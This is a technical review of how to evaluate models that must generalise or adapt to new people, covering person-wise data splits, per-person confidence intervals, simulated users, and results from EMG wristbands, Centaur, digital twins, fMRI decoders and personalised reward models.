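Many studies shuffle all the observations together instead of dividing them by person, so most of each person's observations go into the training set and the rest go into the test set. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the danger with four imaginary people. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and a model tested on a person it hasn't seen would be right about half the time. But if each person supplies ten records and only one of the ten goes into the test set, the training set still has nine records with the same speed and the correct diagnosis. The model can then score 100% by identifying each person from their speed.

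Saeb and colleagues compared splitting data by person with splitting it at random, using phone-sensor recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and lying down. When they split the data by person, the error was 27% with one person for training and one for testing, and it fell to about 7% with 29 people for training and one for testing. With a random split, the error was about 2% however many people they used. Everyone did all six activities, so recognising a person didn't reveal the activity. But with a random split, the model had already been trained on recordings of the same person walking and climbing stairs.

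They also reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and found that 28 (45%) used a random split. Among the 47 papers with usable accuracies, the median error was 5.6% with a random split and 13% with a split by person. The papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole gap.

*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (Ugail, Wirt and Howard, 2026) shows most clearly that identity alone can produce such results. The researchers used brain recordings from 33 people with major depression and 30 without, cut into two-second segments. The probability that a model scored a random segment from a depressed person higher than one from a healthy person was 0.9996 when segments were split randomly between training and testing, and 0.939 when all of a person's segments were kept on the same side of the split.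 The researchers then trained a classifier only to recognise the 63 people and looked up the diagnosis of whoever it named. After averaging over each person's segments, this separated the two groups perfectly.

The random split also made the result look more certain than it was. Across ten repeats, the score had a standard deviation of 0.0004, compared with 0.045 for the split by person. In a separate set of recordings from 15 people over 199 days, Ugail and colleagues attributed 70.2% of the variance in their features to differences between people and only 2.4% to changes between sessions, so a model can easily learn identity from such data.

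*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* describes a check for cases where each person has a single diagnosis. The tester shuffles the diagnoses among people, giving all of one person's records the same new label. This removes any link between the disease and the data, but a model can still learn which label belongs to which person. If the model still beats chance, it is recognising people. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applied this check to movement data after its classifiers had identified every participant correctly under a random split.

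#### What a split by person leaves unsolved

In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) debated the advice to split data by person. Max Little argued that records can be independent draws from a mixture of people, and that a random split then breaks no statistical rule. On this view, splitting by person makes the training and test data differ, so a model may fail only because the training data lack a pattern unique to the held-out person. That may be true, but if a model will be used on new people, their data will differ from the training data in the same way, so the test should include that difference.

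Little's other objection, that splitting by person removes only one shortcut, is harder to answer. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can do well on unseen people by detecting age. He suggests trying both kinds of split and investigating any unexpected gap between their results.

Gaël Varoquaux argued that a model's intended use should determine how the data are split into training and test sets. A model for tracking a known patient should be tested on that patient's later data, and a model for use in new hospitals should be tested on whole sites left out of training. Varoquaux advised against leaving out a single observation at a time, because tiny test sets measure error poorly, and recommended repeated splits that each hold out 10% to 20% of the data.

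In their reply, Saeb and colleagues called reuse of the test data the most important remaining problem. A developer who tries several versions of a model on the people in the test set and keeps the best one has tuned the model to those people, even if it never trained on them. To prevent this, they proposed setting aside a large test set from the start or registering a replication study in advance.

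### Counting people instead of comparisons

Suppose 20 test people each judge 500 pairs. The model is right 70% of the time on average, and the standard deviation between people's accuracies is 10 points. The standard error, which measures how far this average is likely to be from the average for all possible users, is 10/√20, or about 2.2 points. Treating the 10,000 comparisons as independent would instead give √(0.7 × 0.3/10,000), or about 0.5 points. The 95% interval would then be about 69% to 71%, when it should be about 65% to 75%.

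The smaller figure, 0.5, is wrong because all 500 comparisons from one person depend on how well the model suits that person. More comparisons from the same people would hardly help, while adding 20 people would lower the standard error to 1.6. The figure of 0.5 would be about right if the 10,000 comparisons came from 1,000 people who judged ten pairs each.

Resampling by person gives an interval without a formula. A computer draws 20 people at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all the comparisons of each person it draws. One draw might include person 3 twice and leave out person 8. The computer calculates the average accuracy for that draw, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. Ugail and colleagues resampled their 15 people this way 2,000 times and got an interval of 60.9% to 73.7% around their 70.2%.

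To compare two models, the builder should calculate the difference in accuracy for each person and then resample those differences. If one model is 2 points better on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the average difference is 0.9, compared with 2.2 for either model's accuracy alone. It is smaller because people who are hard for one model to predict tend to be hard for the other.

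Treating test choices as independent when several come from the same person can make a 95% interval much narrower. The interval for Shenfeld and colleagues' 28 volunteers reached almost 10 points either side of the average, but it would have reached only about 4.5 if their 420 test choices had been treated as independent.

Repeating the split between seen and unseen people doesn't add people to the data. *One Adapts to Any* averages its results over 20 random splits and reports the standard deviation across them, but on the Reddit summaries every split uses the same 40 annotators. Dividing that standard deviation by √20, as if the splits were independent experiments, would make the result look far too precise.

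### What the model has to beat

To show that an adaptive model works for new people, its builder needs at least three comparisons. Beating the pooled model shows that treating people differently helps. Beating a separate model fitted to the same adaptation examples shows that other people's data help. Beating the model of the most similar training person shows that fitting a new vector is better than reusing an existing one. For a fair comparison, the builder has to choose that person using only the adaptation examples. All the models should also start from the same pretrained features and get the same amount of tuning.

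The pooled model can be hard to beat. *One Adapts to Any* tested several methods on unseen people in PRISM, and Group Preference Optimization only matched the pooled model's 64.2%. VPL reached 64.0%, LoRe 63.1%, and PAL, which describes each person as a mixture of prototypes, 61.4%. The comparison includes neither a separate model for each person nor the model of the most similar person, so we can't tell whether a simpler use of each person's examples would have done as well.

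Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy falls for some people. If adaptation raises accuracy by 4 points for 18 of 20 people and lowers it by 16 points for each of the other two, the average gain is still 2 points. A study should report the spread of accuracy across people, how many people got worse predictions after adaptation, and the accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy.

Finding that group takes care because a person's low test accuracy may partly be bad luck, as with the worst tenth in PRISM. The builder can rank people on half of each person's test observations and measure the bottom group's accuracy on the other half. Groups chosen in advance, such as age bands, avoid this problem. Either way, the test needs many people, because the bottom tenth of 20 people is only two people.

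### New people, new sessions and new tasks

The review *From Functional Nanomaterials to Trustworthy Wearable Sensing Systems* (Choi, Suvindran and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes besides a new person that need separate tests. These include a new session, taking the device off and putting it on again, a different copy of the same garment, a new task, a new environment, and a move from healthy people to patients. Choi and colleagues ask researchers to state which of these changed between training and testing and which stayed the same.

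A model can do worse on another day even for the same person. Ugail and colleagues trained a classifier on one day's brain recordings to recognise 15 people. It was right 98.7% of the time on other segments from that day and 75.0% of the time on recordings from 199 days later.

New tasks can be as hard for a model as new people. Choi and colleagues describe results from emg2pose, a dataset for estimating hand positions from muscle signals, with 193 participants. The average error in joint angle was 12.2° for new people making familiar kinds of movement, 15.2° for familiar people making new kinds of movement, and 15.8° when both were new. The three test sets contain different data, so the differences don't show exactly how much each change raises the error.

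The same distinction applies to chatbots. If the test people judge the same pairs of answers as the training people, the model may already have learned which answer in each pair is more popular. A test with new people and new questions removes this advantage.

Choi and colleagues also count calibration, the collection of adaptation examples from a new wearer, as a burden of using the device. They ask studies to report the minutes of data, the number of labelled samples, the equipment needed to label them and the number of sessions. Studies should also say whether the wearer removed the device between calibration and testing. If removing it spoils the calibration, the wearer has to recalibrate before each use, which would take 100 labelled movements for 20 gestures with five examples of each.

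A study also needs enough people to measure the benefit of calibration. In one glove study that Choi and colleagues describe, the average error for large hands was 4.2° with calibration and 7.1° without it. Each average comes from a single person, and a different person in each case, so the gap may have little to do with calibration.

### Simulated people as test subjects

Recruiting people is expensive, so many researchers test personalisation on simulated users. Some simulated users, like Barreto and colleagues' synthetic raters, follow a formula, and others are language models instructed to play a particular person. Simulated users are useful for checking whether a method can find differences the researcher knows are there.

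Simulated users are often easier to learn about than real people. Many answer with perfect consistency, so testing on them can greatly understate how many examples a real person must supply. Simulated users also differ only in ways their designer chose, so a model built around the same few differences can describe nearly all of them.

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million simulated preferences. In their task on reviews, the simulated users varied in whether they wanted positive or negative reviews and short or long ones. When a written persona was too vague to produce a clear preference, the researchers refined it until it did. The personalised answers beat unpersonalised ones 87% of the time for simulated users and 70% of the time for real people. The first figure is an average over three tasks and the second covers only open-ended questions,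 so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much performance fell between simulated users and real people. Still, the result shows that training on simulated users can improve answers for real people.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment on real people and on simulated versions of them. Two years after the original PRISM study, they brought back 530 of its participants to talk with four chatbots without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then simulated each participant using that person's profile. Overall, the simulated users ranked the chatbots in roughly the same order as the real people did. But in individual judgements, they agreed with their real counterparts far less than the real people agreed with themselves. The simulated users also discussed different topics and were influenced more by where an answer appeared on the screen.

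A simulator can rank chatbots correctly on average even if it is wrong about most individuals, as long as the errors cancel out. But a test of an adaptive model depends on the differences between individuals, which the simulator reproduced poorly. Adding more simulated users doesn't solve this, because users simulated by one language model all share its tendencies. Resampling a thousand of them gives a narrow confidence interval that may not include the result for real people.

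Simulated users can also make a system look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks, using the same AI agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. When GPT-4o simulated the user, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. The people were playing assigned customers, so real customers might differ even more from the simulators.

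Better instructions didn't readily make simulators more like people. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people, its overall similarity to real users fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between the behaviour of real users and that of 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some human behaviours and invented others. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour began to narrow the gap.

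Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. Even the smaller test may need many people when the model is adaptive. In the earlier comparison of two models on 20 people, the standard error was 0.9 points, which is about as large as many of the gains that researchers report over a pooled model.

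## Results on new people from choices, muscle signals and brain scans

How much data a new person has to supply depends heavily on the kind of data. A wristband that reads muscle signals can work for a new wearer almost at once. A model of behaviour in psychology experiments learns about a participant from their earlier choices. Decoders that turn brain scans into pictures have usually needed at least an hour of scanning from each new person.

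### A wristband for people it has never met

CTRL-labs, a group at Meta, built a wristband that detects the electrical activity of the muscles that move the hand. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes three uses for it: moving a cursor by bending the wrist, giving commands with small finger and thumb movements, and writing text by moving the fingers as if holding a pen.

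The group first tested how well separate models transfer from one person to another. They took 100 people who had each recorded gestures in at least five sessions, putting the band on again each time. They trained a model on up to four of a person's sessions and tested it on another. Training on more sessions made a model much better for that person but hardly better for anyone else. For 98% of the people, their own model worked better than any of the other 99.

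Kaifosh and Reardon also looked for clusters of people whose models worked for one another and found no obvious ones. Nobody's model worked well for everyone else, either. Giving a new person the model of the most similar person would take the least work, but it therefore looks unpromising here, at least with 100 people to choose from.

They then trained pooled models, which they call generic, and tested them on people whose data was not in the training set. The errors below are for the larger network in each task and come from the curves they fitted to their results.

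| Task | Unseen people tested | Error with the fewest training people | Error with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of wrist movement | 22 | 11.0° per second (20 people) | 10.2° per second (130 people) |
| Which of nine gestures | 100 | 20% (40 people) | 8% (4,800 people) |
| Handwritten characters | 50 | 45% (25 people) | 8% (6,527 people) |

For handwriting, the curve is approximately

error (%) = 2.1 + 26.1 × N^(−0.36)

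where N is the number of training people in hundreds. Each doubling of N removes about 22% of the error above 2.1%. For wrist movement, a doubling removes less than 3% of the error. The 2.1% is the error that the curve would approach with unlimited people, but it's an extrapolation and nobody has measured it.

Each person in the handwriting experiment supplied about 75 minutes of recording on average, so adding people also added data. Its results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from more varied people and how much from more hours of recording. Comparing 100 people recorded for an hour each with 1,000 people recorded for six minutes each would separate the two.

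#### Why one model can serve everybody here

People may want opposite answers from a chatbot, but pinching finger and thumb together is the same gesture for everyone, and only the muscle signals differ. A pooled network can learn to recognize many different signals as a pinch, and it has difficulty only if one person's pinch produces a signal similar to another person's tap.

This problem seems serious in the raw recordings. Kaifosh and Reardon measured the distances between signals and found that signals from two people making the same gesture often differed as much as signals from two different gestures. The trained network largely overcame this problem. In its later layers, the gesture accounted for a growing share of the variation, while the share due to the wearer's identity did not grow.

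#### What a new wearer still has to do

In live tests, 17 people new to the system tried the wrist task, 24 tried the gestures and 20 tried the handwriting, and all of them completed every trial. The median handwriting speed was 20.9 words per minute, compared with 25.1 for another group who wrote on a surface with a bare finger or hand. The band was also slower than ordinary devices. People took a median of 1.51 seconds to reach a target with the wrist, but only 0.68 seconds with a laptop's trackpad.

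The wrist test began with a short calibration. Each wearer bent the wrist quickly back and forth to set the range of speeds, and 3 of the 17 had to repeat this. Kaifosh and Reardon say that the decoders needed no calibration for each person, but this is true only of the networks' weights.

People also adapted to the model. During the practice round for handwriting, staff coached about 80% of the participants, mostly to write faster and more smoothly. A test on stored recordings would miss this adaptation. The coaching also makes the live results hard to compare with a chatbot's, because chatbot users aren't coached to have more typical preferences.

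#### Twenty minutes of the wearer's own handwriting

To see how much personal data would help, the group fine-tuned all the weights of the handwriting model separately for each of 40 people it had not been trained on, using between 1 and 20 minutes of each person's writing. Fine-tuning lowered the average error at every amount of data tested, regardless of how many people the original model had been trained on.

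The size of the gain depends on how it is summarised. With 6,400 people in the training set and 20 minutes of personal data, the median error fell by 16%. For the largest model, the median of the individual improvements was 8.35%, and results improved for 88% of people. The people for whom the original model worked worst gained the most, while results got slightly worse for a few people for whom it already worked well. Stopping the fine-tuning early reduced those losses, but it requires setting aside some of the person's data to decide when to stop.

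The improvement was specific to the person. When Kaifosh and Reardon fine-tuned the largest model on one person and tested it on another, the error rose by about 9% on average, and it fell in only 7% of such pairs.

They also worked out how much data from other people would give the same improvement as data from the wearer. For a model trained on 25 people, 20 minutes from the wearer helped as much as another 14,000 minutes from others, about seven times the amount the model had started with. For a model trained on 200 people, one minute from the wearer helped as much as those 14,000 minutes. As the training group grew, personal data gave a smaller percentage gain, but replacing each minute of it took far more data from other people.

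### Centaur and a participant's earlier choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected data from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, with the instructions followed by every choice and its outcome. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a set of added weights 0.15% as large.

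Centaur was trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%. Its weights do not change for a new participant. When it predicts someone's fiftieth choice, its input includes the first 49, so its prediction can reflect whether this person takes risks or tends to repeat what worked. For the first choice, it has only the instructions and what it has learned about people in general.

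The measure was the negative log-likelihood. For each choice, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person did, so lower values mean better predictions.

| Model | Average negative log-likelihood | Equivalent probability for the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.58 | 56% |

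The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists designed for particular kinds of task. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment, which is more convincing evidence than the significance tests. Those tests treat nearly a million responses as independent, although the responses come from only about 6,000 people, so they exaggerate the certainty of the result.

#### What the cognitive models were not allowed to do

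The comparison is less even than it looks because Binz and colleagues pooled the cognitive models. They fitted one joint set of parameters for each model to all the training participants and used those parameters for every held-out person.

Some of these models do use a participant's history. A reinforcement-learning model, for example, raises its estimate of an option's value after the option yields a reward. But the parameter that controls how quickly the estimate changes had the same value for fast and slow learners in this test. Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to infer how quickly they learned.

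A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half the participants repeat their previous choice 90% of the time, and the other half do so 50% of the time. A pooled model that predicts a 70% chance of repeating for everyone has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.61, compared with 0.51 for a model that is told each participant's group. The difference of 0.10 comes entirely from that information, and it's nearly as large as Centaur's lead of 0.12.

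The result shows that Centaur predicts new people better than cognitive models with fixed, average parameters do, but not that it would beat the same models if they could also adjust to each person. Estimating each held-out person's parameters with partial pooling would make that a fair test. Having the history is not enough by itself to beat the cognitive models, however, since the original Llama was given the same text and did slightly worse than they did.

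Another part of the same paper suggests that the gap can close. Binz and colleagues examined an experiment in which people chose between two products using expert ratings, and this time they fitted the cognitive models to each participant individually. They scored the models with the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. A simple model that mixed two rules of thumb scored 71.7, and Centaur scored 72.5. The simple model had two advantages. The researchers designed it after studying the choices that Centaur predicted well and an earlier version of the simple model missed, and they scored it on the same choices they had fitted it to.

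#### New people in new experiments

Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data. In one, researchers had replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and Centaur scored 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a cognitive model (lower is better). In another, people chose among three options instead of two. Centaur scored 0.42, while the cognitive model, with parameters fitted to the most similar experiment in the training data, scored 0.98. The original Llama, a general language model, scored 0.62, so it also transferred better than the cognitive model.

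Predicting the next choice is easier than simulating a whole session, because the model gets the person's real history at every step, so its mistakes cannot build up. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur simulate whole sessions in three experiments, using its own earlier choices as the history. In one, Centaur's average score was 54.1 and people's was 52.8. In another, its simulated participants showed about the same mixture of learning strategies as real ones. Both results compare groups, so they don't show how well Centaur simulates a particular person.

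Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, accept that Centaur predicts choices well but found that the behaviour it generates differs systematically from people's. They conclude that it can't yet stand in for participants. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. In some tasks, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the choices rather than on understanding the task.

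That second criticism matters a great deal if the aim is a theory of the mind, and Binz and colleagues describe turning the model into such a theory as the next step. It matters less for predicting what a new person will do, because a model should use patterns in that person's earlier choices. Still, good predictions in a familiar kind of experiment don't guarantee good ones when the instructions change what people ought to do.

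### Interviews and digital twins

A person can also supply information unrelated to the task. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people about their lives for two hours each. They then had a language model use each transcript to answer surveys as that person would.

On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulated answers matched the person's own about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers about 81% of the time. The widely quoted figure of 85% is the simulation's match rate relative to people's match rate with themselves, not the share of answers it got right. On the same relative scale, a model that knew only basic demographic facts, such as age and sex, reached 71%, so the interview added about 14 points.

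Results for groups looked much better. Park and colleagues also ran five experiments on both the people and their simulations. The two sets of effect sizes had a correlation of 0.98, but five effects is a small number.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. It uses digital twins, which are language models given a person's answers to a large set of earlier questions. Across 19 new studies, it compares a panel of Americans with their twins on 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's did.

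The same model can look very different when judged by accuracy and by correlation. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a model that answers yes for everyone is right 80% of the time but can't tell us who will say no. Peng and colleagues found that detailed personal data helped the twins predict how people differ. The data did not much improve predictions of a person's exact answer or of the population's average, so in this study the twins weren't reliable for groups either.

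The results of the two studies probably differ partly because the language model had to predict different things, though the studies also used different data and scores. Many questions on the General Social Survey concern politics, religion and family, which people are likely to discuss in a two-hour interview about their lives. The 19 later studies covered a wide range of new situations, where a person's past answers may be little help in predicting what they will do.

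### Reconstructing what someone saw from a brain scan

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain, which follow the activity of nerve cells. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. A decoder is trained to reconstruct a photograph from the voxel activity of someone looking at it.

Brains differ in shape and in where they process different kinds of information, so voxel 5,000 in one person doesn't correspond to voxel 5,000 in another. The number of voxels also differs. Until a few years ago, researchers mostly trained a separate decoder for each person on dozens of hours of scans.

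In *MindEye2*, Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024) shared most of the decoder across people. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each spent 30 to 40 hours in a scanner looking at photographs. Each person has their own linear map, which turns the activity in 13,000 to 18,000 voxels into 4,096 numbers, and the rest of the decoder is the same for everyone. The researchers trained the maps and the shared part together on seven people, then fine-tuned the model on an eighth. People don't have to look at the same photographs, which makes it easier to add someone new.

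The personal part is a map from 13,000 voxels to 4,096 numbers. It has about 53 million entries, while Maia4All stores 128 numbers for each chess player. An hour of scanning covers only 750 photographs, so the map relies heavily on a penalty on large weights to avoid overfitting.

This design also shows that sharing parameters is necessary but not always sufficient for predicting a newcomer. Without scans from the new person, MindEye2 has no map for them, so the shared part has no input. No default like the average person vector is available, because different people's maps take different numbers of inputs.

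#### One hour compared with forty

Scotti and colleagues averaged their results over the four people who had completed all 40 hours, leaving each one out in turn. One test gives the decoder a scan and 300 photographs and asks it to pick the one the person saw. With 40 hours from the new person, it was right 98.3% of the time. With one hour, it was right 57.4% of the time, when guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. (Early versions of the paper swapped this score with that of the reverse test, which picks the scan that belongs to a photograph.)

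According to Scotti and colleagues, one hour of data gives reconstructions about as good as those of a single-person model trained on 40 times as much. The comparison depends on which single-person model is used. The table includes two, an influential early method by Takagi and Nishimoto and the group's previous system, MindEye1. It also includes *ZEBRA*, a later method that uses no data from the new person and that Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested on the same four people. Pixel correlation compares the reconstruction with the photograph directly. Identification is how often a vision network rates the reconstruction as closer to the right photograph than to a random one, so 50% is chance.

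| Method | Scans from the new person | Pixel correlation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 40 hours | 0.322 | 98.6% |
| MindEye1 | 40 hours | 0.319 | 96.9% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 40 hours | 0.246 | 85.6% |
| MindEye2 | 1 hour | 0.195 | 90.6% |
| ZEBRA | none | 0.131 or 0.153 | 81.8% |

With one hour of scanning, MindEye2 performs about as well as the method of Takagi and Nishimoto, better on some measures and worse on others. It performs clearly worse than MindEye1 does with 40 hours, though it needs far less scanning.

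The other people's data helped most when the new person had supplied little. Scotti and colleagues varied the amount of data from one person and compared the shared model with one trained from scratch. With 10 or 30 minutes of scans, training from scratch was unstable and may have produced similar nonsense whatever the person was looking at. As the amount of data grew, the two models' results became more alike, as we would expect from the formula for partial pooling.

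#### Doing without the hour

ZEBRA avoids the personal map by first converting every scan to an image of the same size that preserves where in the brain the activity occurred. It then splits the features it computes into two parts. To remove information about who the person is while keeping information about what they saw, training changes the features until a second network can't identify the person from the first part.

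Wang and colleagues trained ZEBRA on seven people and tested it on the eighth. It clearly beat another method they had adapted to work without new data. The paper's introduction and results section give different pixel correlations for this test, so the table shows both.

They also say that ZEBRA matches fully fine-tuned methods on several measures. Their leading example is structural similarity, on which ZEBRA scored 0.375 or 0.384 and NeuroPictor, a fine-tuned method, scored 0.375. This is weak evidence, since Scotti and colleagues found that nonsensical reconstructions could also do well on it. On pixel correlation, NeuroPictor reached 0.229, well above ZEBRA.

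*The Pictorial Cortex* (2026), published a few months later, still calls decoding without any data from the new person "largely unsolved". *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) needs some brain scans from the new person but does not retrain the model. Its model reads a small set of photographs together with the person's brain responses to them, much as Centaur reads earlier choices. From these examples it infers how this person's brain responds to images, then works backwards from a new scan to what the person probably saw. The paper reports that this works across people and across scanners. The model recovers the meaning of an image, such as what it contains, which is less demanding than matching its pixels.

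### What people share and what each one has to supply

Muscle signals and brain scans differ from person to person, but the right answer is the same for everyone who makes the same gesture or sees the same photograph. With choices, the right answer can differ between people even when the input is identical.

How well a model can do without prior data from a newcomer depends partly on whether its input carries information about that person. A muscle signal carries some information about whose arm it came from, so a pooled network that has seen enough arms can interpret it correctly without being told who is wearing the band. A question about risk carries no information about the person reading it, so predicting how a newcomer differs from the average requires facts about the newcomer, such as earlier choices, an interview or demographic details, no matter how many other people have answered.

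Muscle signals also have a more similar format across people than brain scans do. The wristband always records 16 channels around the wrist, though it shifts a little each time someone puts it on, whereas the arrangement of voxels differs from person to person. MindEye2 needs an hour of scans from each new person, much of it to learn how to read that particular brain. Methods such as ZEBRA try to replace that hour with a common format for everyone's scans.

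It is less clear how much adding people to the training data would help in each case. Binz and colleagues did not report how Centaur's accuracy changes with the number of participants. For brain scans, *The Pictorial Cortex* cites a study of 177 people in which accuracy on unseen people depended strongly on how many people were in the training data. MindEye2 and ZEBRA trained on only seven people. Existing datasets tend to have either a few people who saw thousands of images or many people who saw very few. *The Pictorial Cortex* therefore combines four datasets so that researchers can study the effects of the number of people and the number of images together.

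The handwriting results allow a rough comparison between training on more people and adding data from the wearer. If the fitted curve continues to hold, doubling the training group from about 6,500 people to 13,000 would lower the error on new people from 7.9% to 6.6%, a reduction of 16%. Twenty minutes of the wearer's own writing reduced the median error by the same percentage. However, adding 6,500 volunteers would improve the model for everyone who later wears the band, rather than for just one person.

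## When separate models do better, and whom a shared model serves badly

In most of the comparisons so far, each person supplied little data, which favours a shared model. Dong and colleagues instead studied only five to eight users and trained separate models on as many as 100,000 preference comparisons each. They built their reward models on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023.

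Dong and colleagues used three datasets. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing preferences about an answer's expertise, informativeness and style. On 98% of its pairs, at least 30% of the users disagree with the majority. The eight users from PersonalLLM are reward models, and they reach that level of disagreement on only 16% of pairs. From the Reddit summaries, the researchers selected the five human annotators who had judged the most pairs, and these annotators reached it on 27%.

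Three of the eight methods are a pretrained reward model with no further training, a pooled model, and a separate model for each user. The other five adapt to the user. One of them, Personalized RM, learns a vector for each user ID. Its training combines two losses, one computed with the user's own vector and one with a generic vector for all users.

| Dataset | Training comparisons | Pooled | Separate | Personalized RM |
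|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 1,000 | 50% | 74% | 55% |
| P-SOUPS | 10,000 | 50% | 79% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS | 50,000 | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 10,000 | 73% | 81% | 82% |
| PersonalLLM | 100,000 | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| Reddit summaries | 1,000 | 59% | 56% | 57% |
| Reddit summaries | 10,000 | 60% | 61% | 66% |
| Reddit summaries | 35,000 | 64% | 62% | 68% |

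With all the data, Personalized RM was the most accurate method on every dataset, beating the separate models by two to six points. The separate models came second on both simulated datasets. On the real annotators, they were slightly less accurate than the pooled model, and at every size they were less accurate than the pretrained reward model, which was right 65% of the time.

The choice of method mattered more when users disagreed more. On the Reddit summaries, the methods scored between 59% and 68%, except for one that put three of the user's past choices into a language model's prompt and did no better than chance. On P-SOUPS, Personalized RM scored 36 points higher than a model that received the user's ID as text in front of the question. Both models received the user's identity, but only Personalized RM learned to use it.

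The first row of the table shows the benchmark's clearest win for separate models. In the normal model, partial pooling with the right weight never does worse than a separate estimate, but a neural network has to learn from the data how much to rely on the person vector. On P-SOUPS, the users' choices nearly cancel out, so other people's data help little until the network can tell the users apart. These users also never contradict themselves, so σ² and the crossing point σ²/τ² are both zero, and the benchmark favours separate models even before accounting for the sample sizes.

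### How much there is to gain

Dong and colleagues use the phrase "room for personalisation" for the gap between the accuracy of the best single model for everyone and a higher accuracy, the person's own consistency. Consistency here means how often the person would make the same choice again.

They estimate the lower figure by checking how often each user agrees with the majority. On P-SOUPS, agreement is 51% to 59% and the users are perfectly consistent, which leaves a gap of 41 to 49 points. On the Reddit summaries, agreement is 81% to 87%. Nobody measured how consistent these annotators were, but Dong and colleagues think people's consistency is unlikely to exceed 90%, which would leave a gap of three to nine points.

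The true ceiling on a model's accuracy is somewhat higher than the person's consistency. Someone who picks their favourite of two answers 95% of the time will give the same answer twice about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), but a model that always predicts the favourite will be right 95% of the time. With that ceiling, the room for improvement on the Reddit summaries would be 8 to 14 points.

Models can still make many errors where personalisation has little room to help. On the Reddit summaries, no method reached 70% accuracy, although the majority's choice matches each annotator's at least 81% of the time. Most of the errors were therefore about preferences that the annotators share, and better personalisation wouldn't fix them.

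### New users with 30 to 300 comparisons

Dong and colleagues also tested new simulated users from PersonalLLM, and here a shared model did much better. The best method was Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which feeds the numbers that LLaMA-2 computes for each text into a six-layer network. During training, the network receives a user's choices on some pairs of texts and predicts the same user's choices on other pairs. It repeats this with many sets of comparisons, so it learns to infer a new user's tastes from examples without any change to its weights.

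| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model fine-tuned on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Separate models trained on the full data were right 85% of the time, which GPO matched with 100 comparisons. The results don't include separate models trained on only 30 to 300 comparisons. Separate models for the existing users reached 74% with 1,000 comparisons, so they probably wouldn't have come close to GPO with fewer.

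GPO did less well on other datasets. On P-SOUPS, it stayed at chance for existing users however much data it had. Dong and colleagues attribute this to how strongly P-SOUPS users disagree, and disagreement that strong is much rarer in PersonalLLM. *One Adapts to Any* found that GPO only matched a pooled model for real unseen people in PRISM.

### Thirty-six minutes and a hundred observations

Two small studies of body signals support opposite conclusions about separate models. *A Comparison of Personalized and Generalized Approaches to Emotion Recognition* (Li and Washington, 2024) used recordings of 15 people's heart activity, skin conductance, breathing and other signals, about 36 minutes per person. A network classified each person's state as neutral, stressed or amused. Separate models were right 95% of the time, compared with 68% for a pooled model trained on the other 14 people and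 67% for one trained on all 15.

In the other study, *Uncertainty quantification in neural-network based pain intensity estimation*, Ozek, Lu and colleagues (2024) predicted pain on a scale from 0 to 4 from the skin conductance of 87 people exposed to heat. Each model gave a range meant to contain the true pain level a certain share of the time. If two models' ranges contain the true level equally often, the narrower range is more informative.

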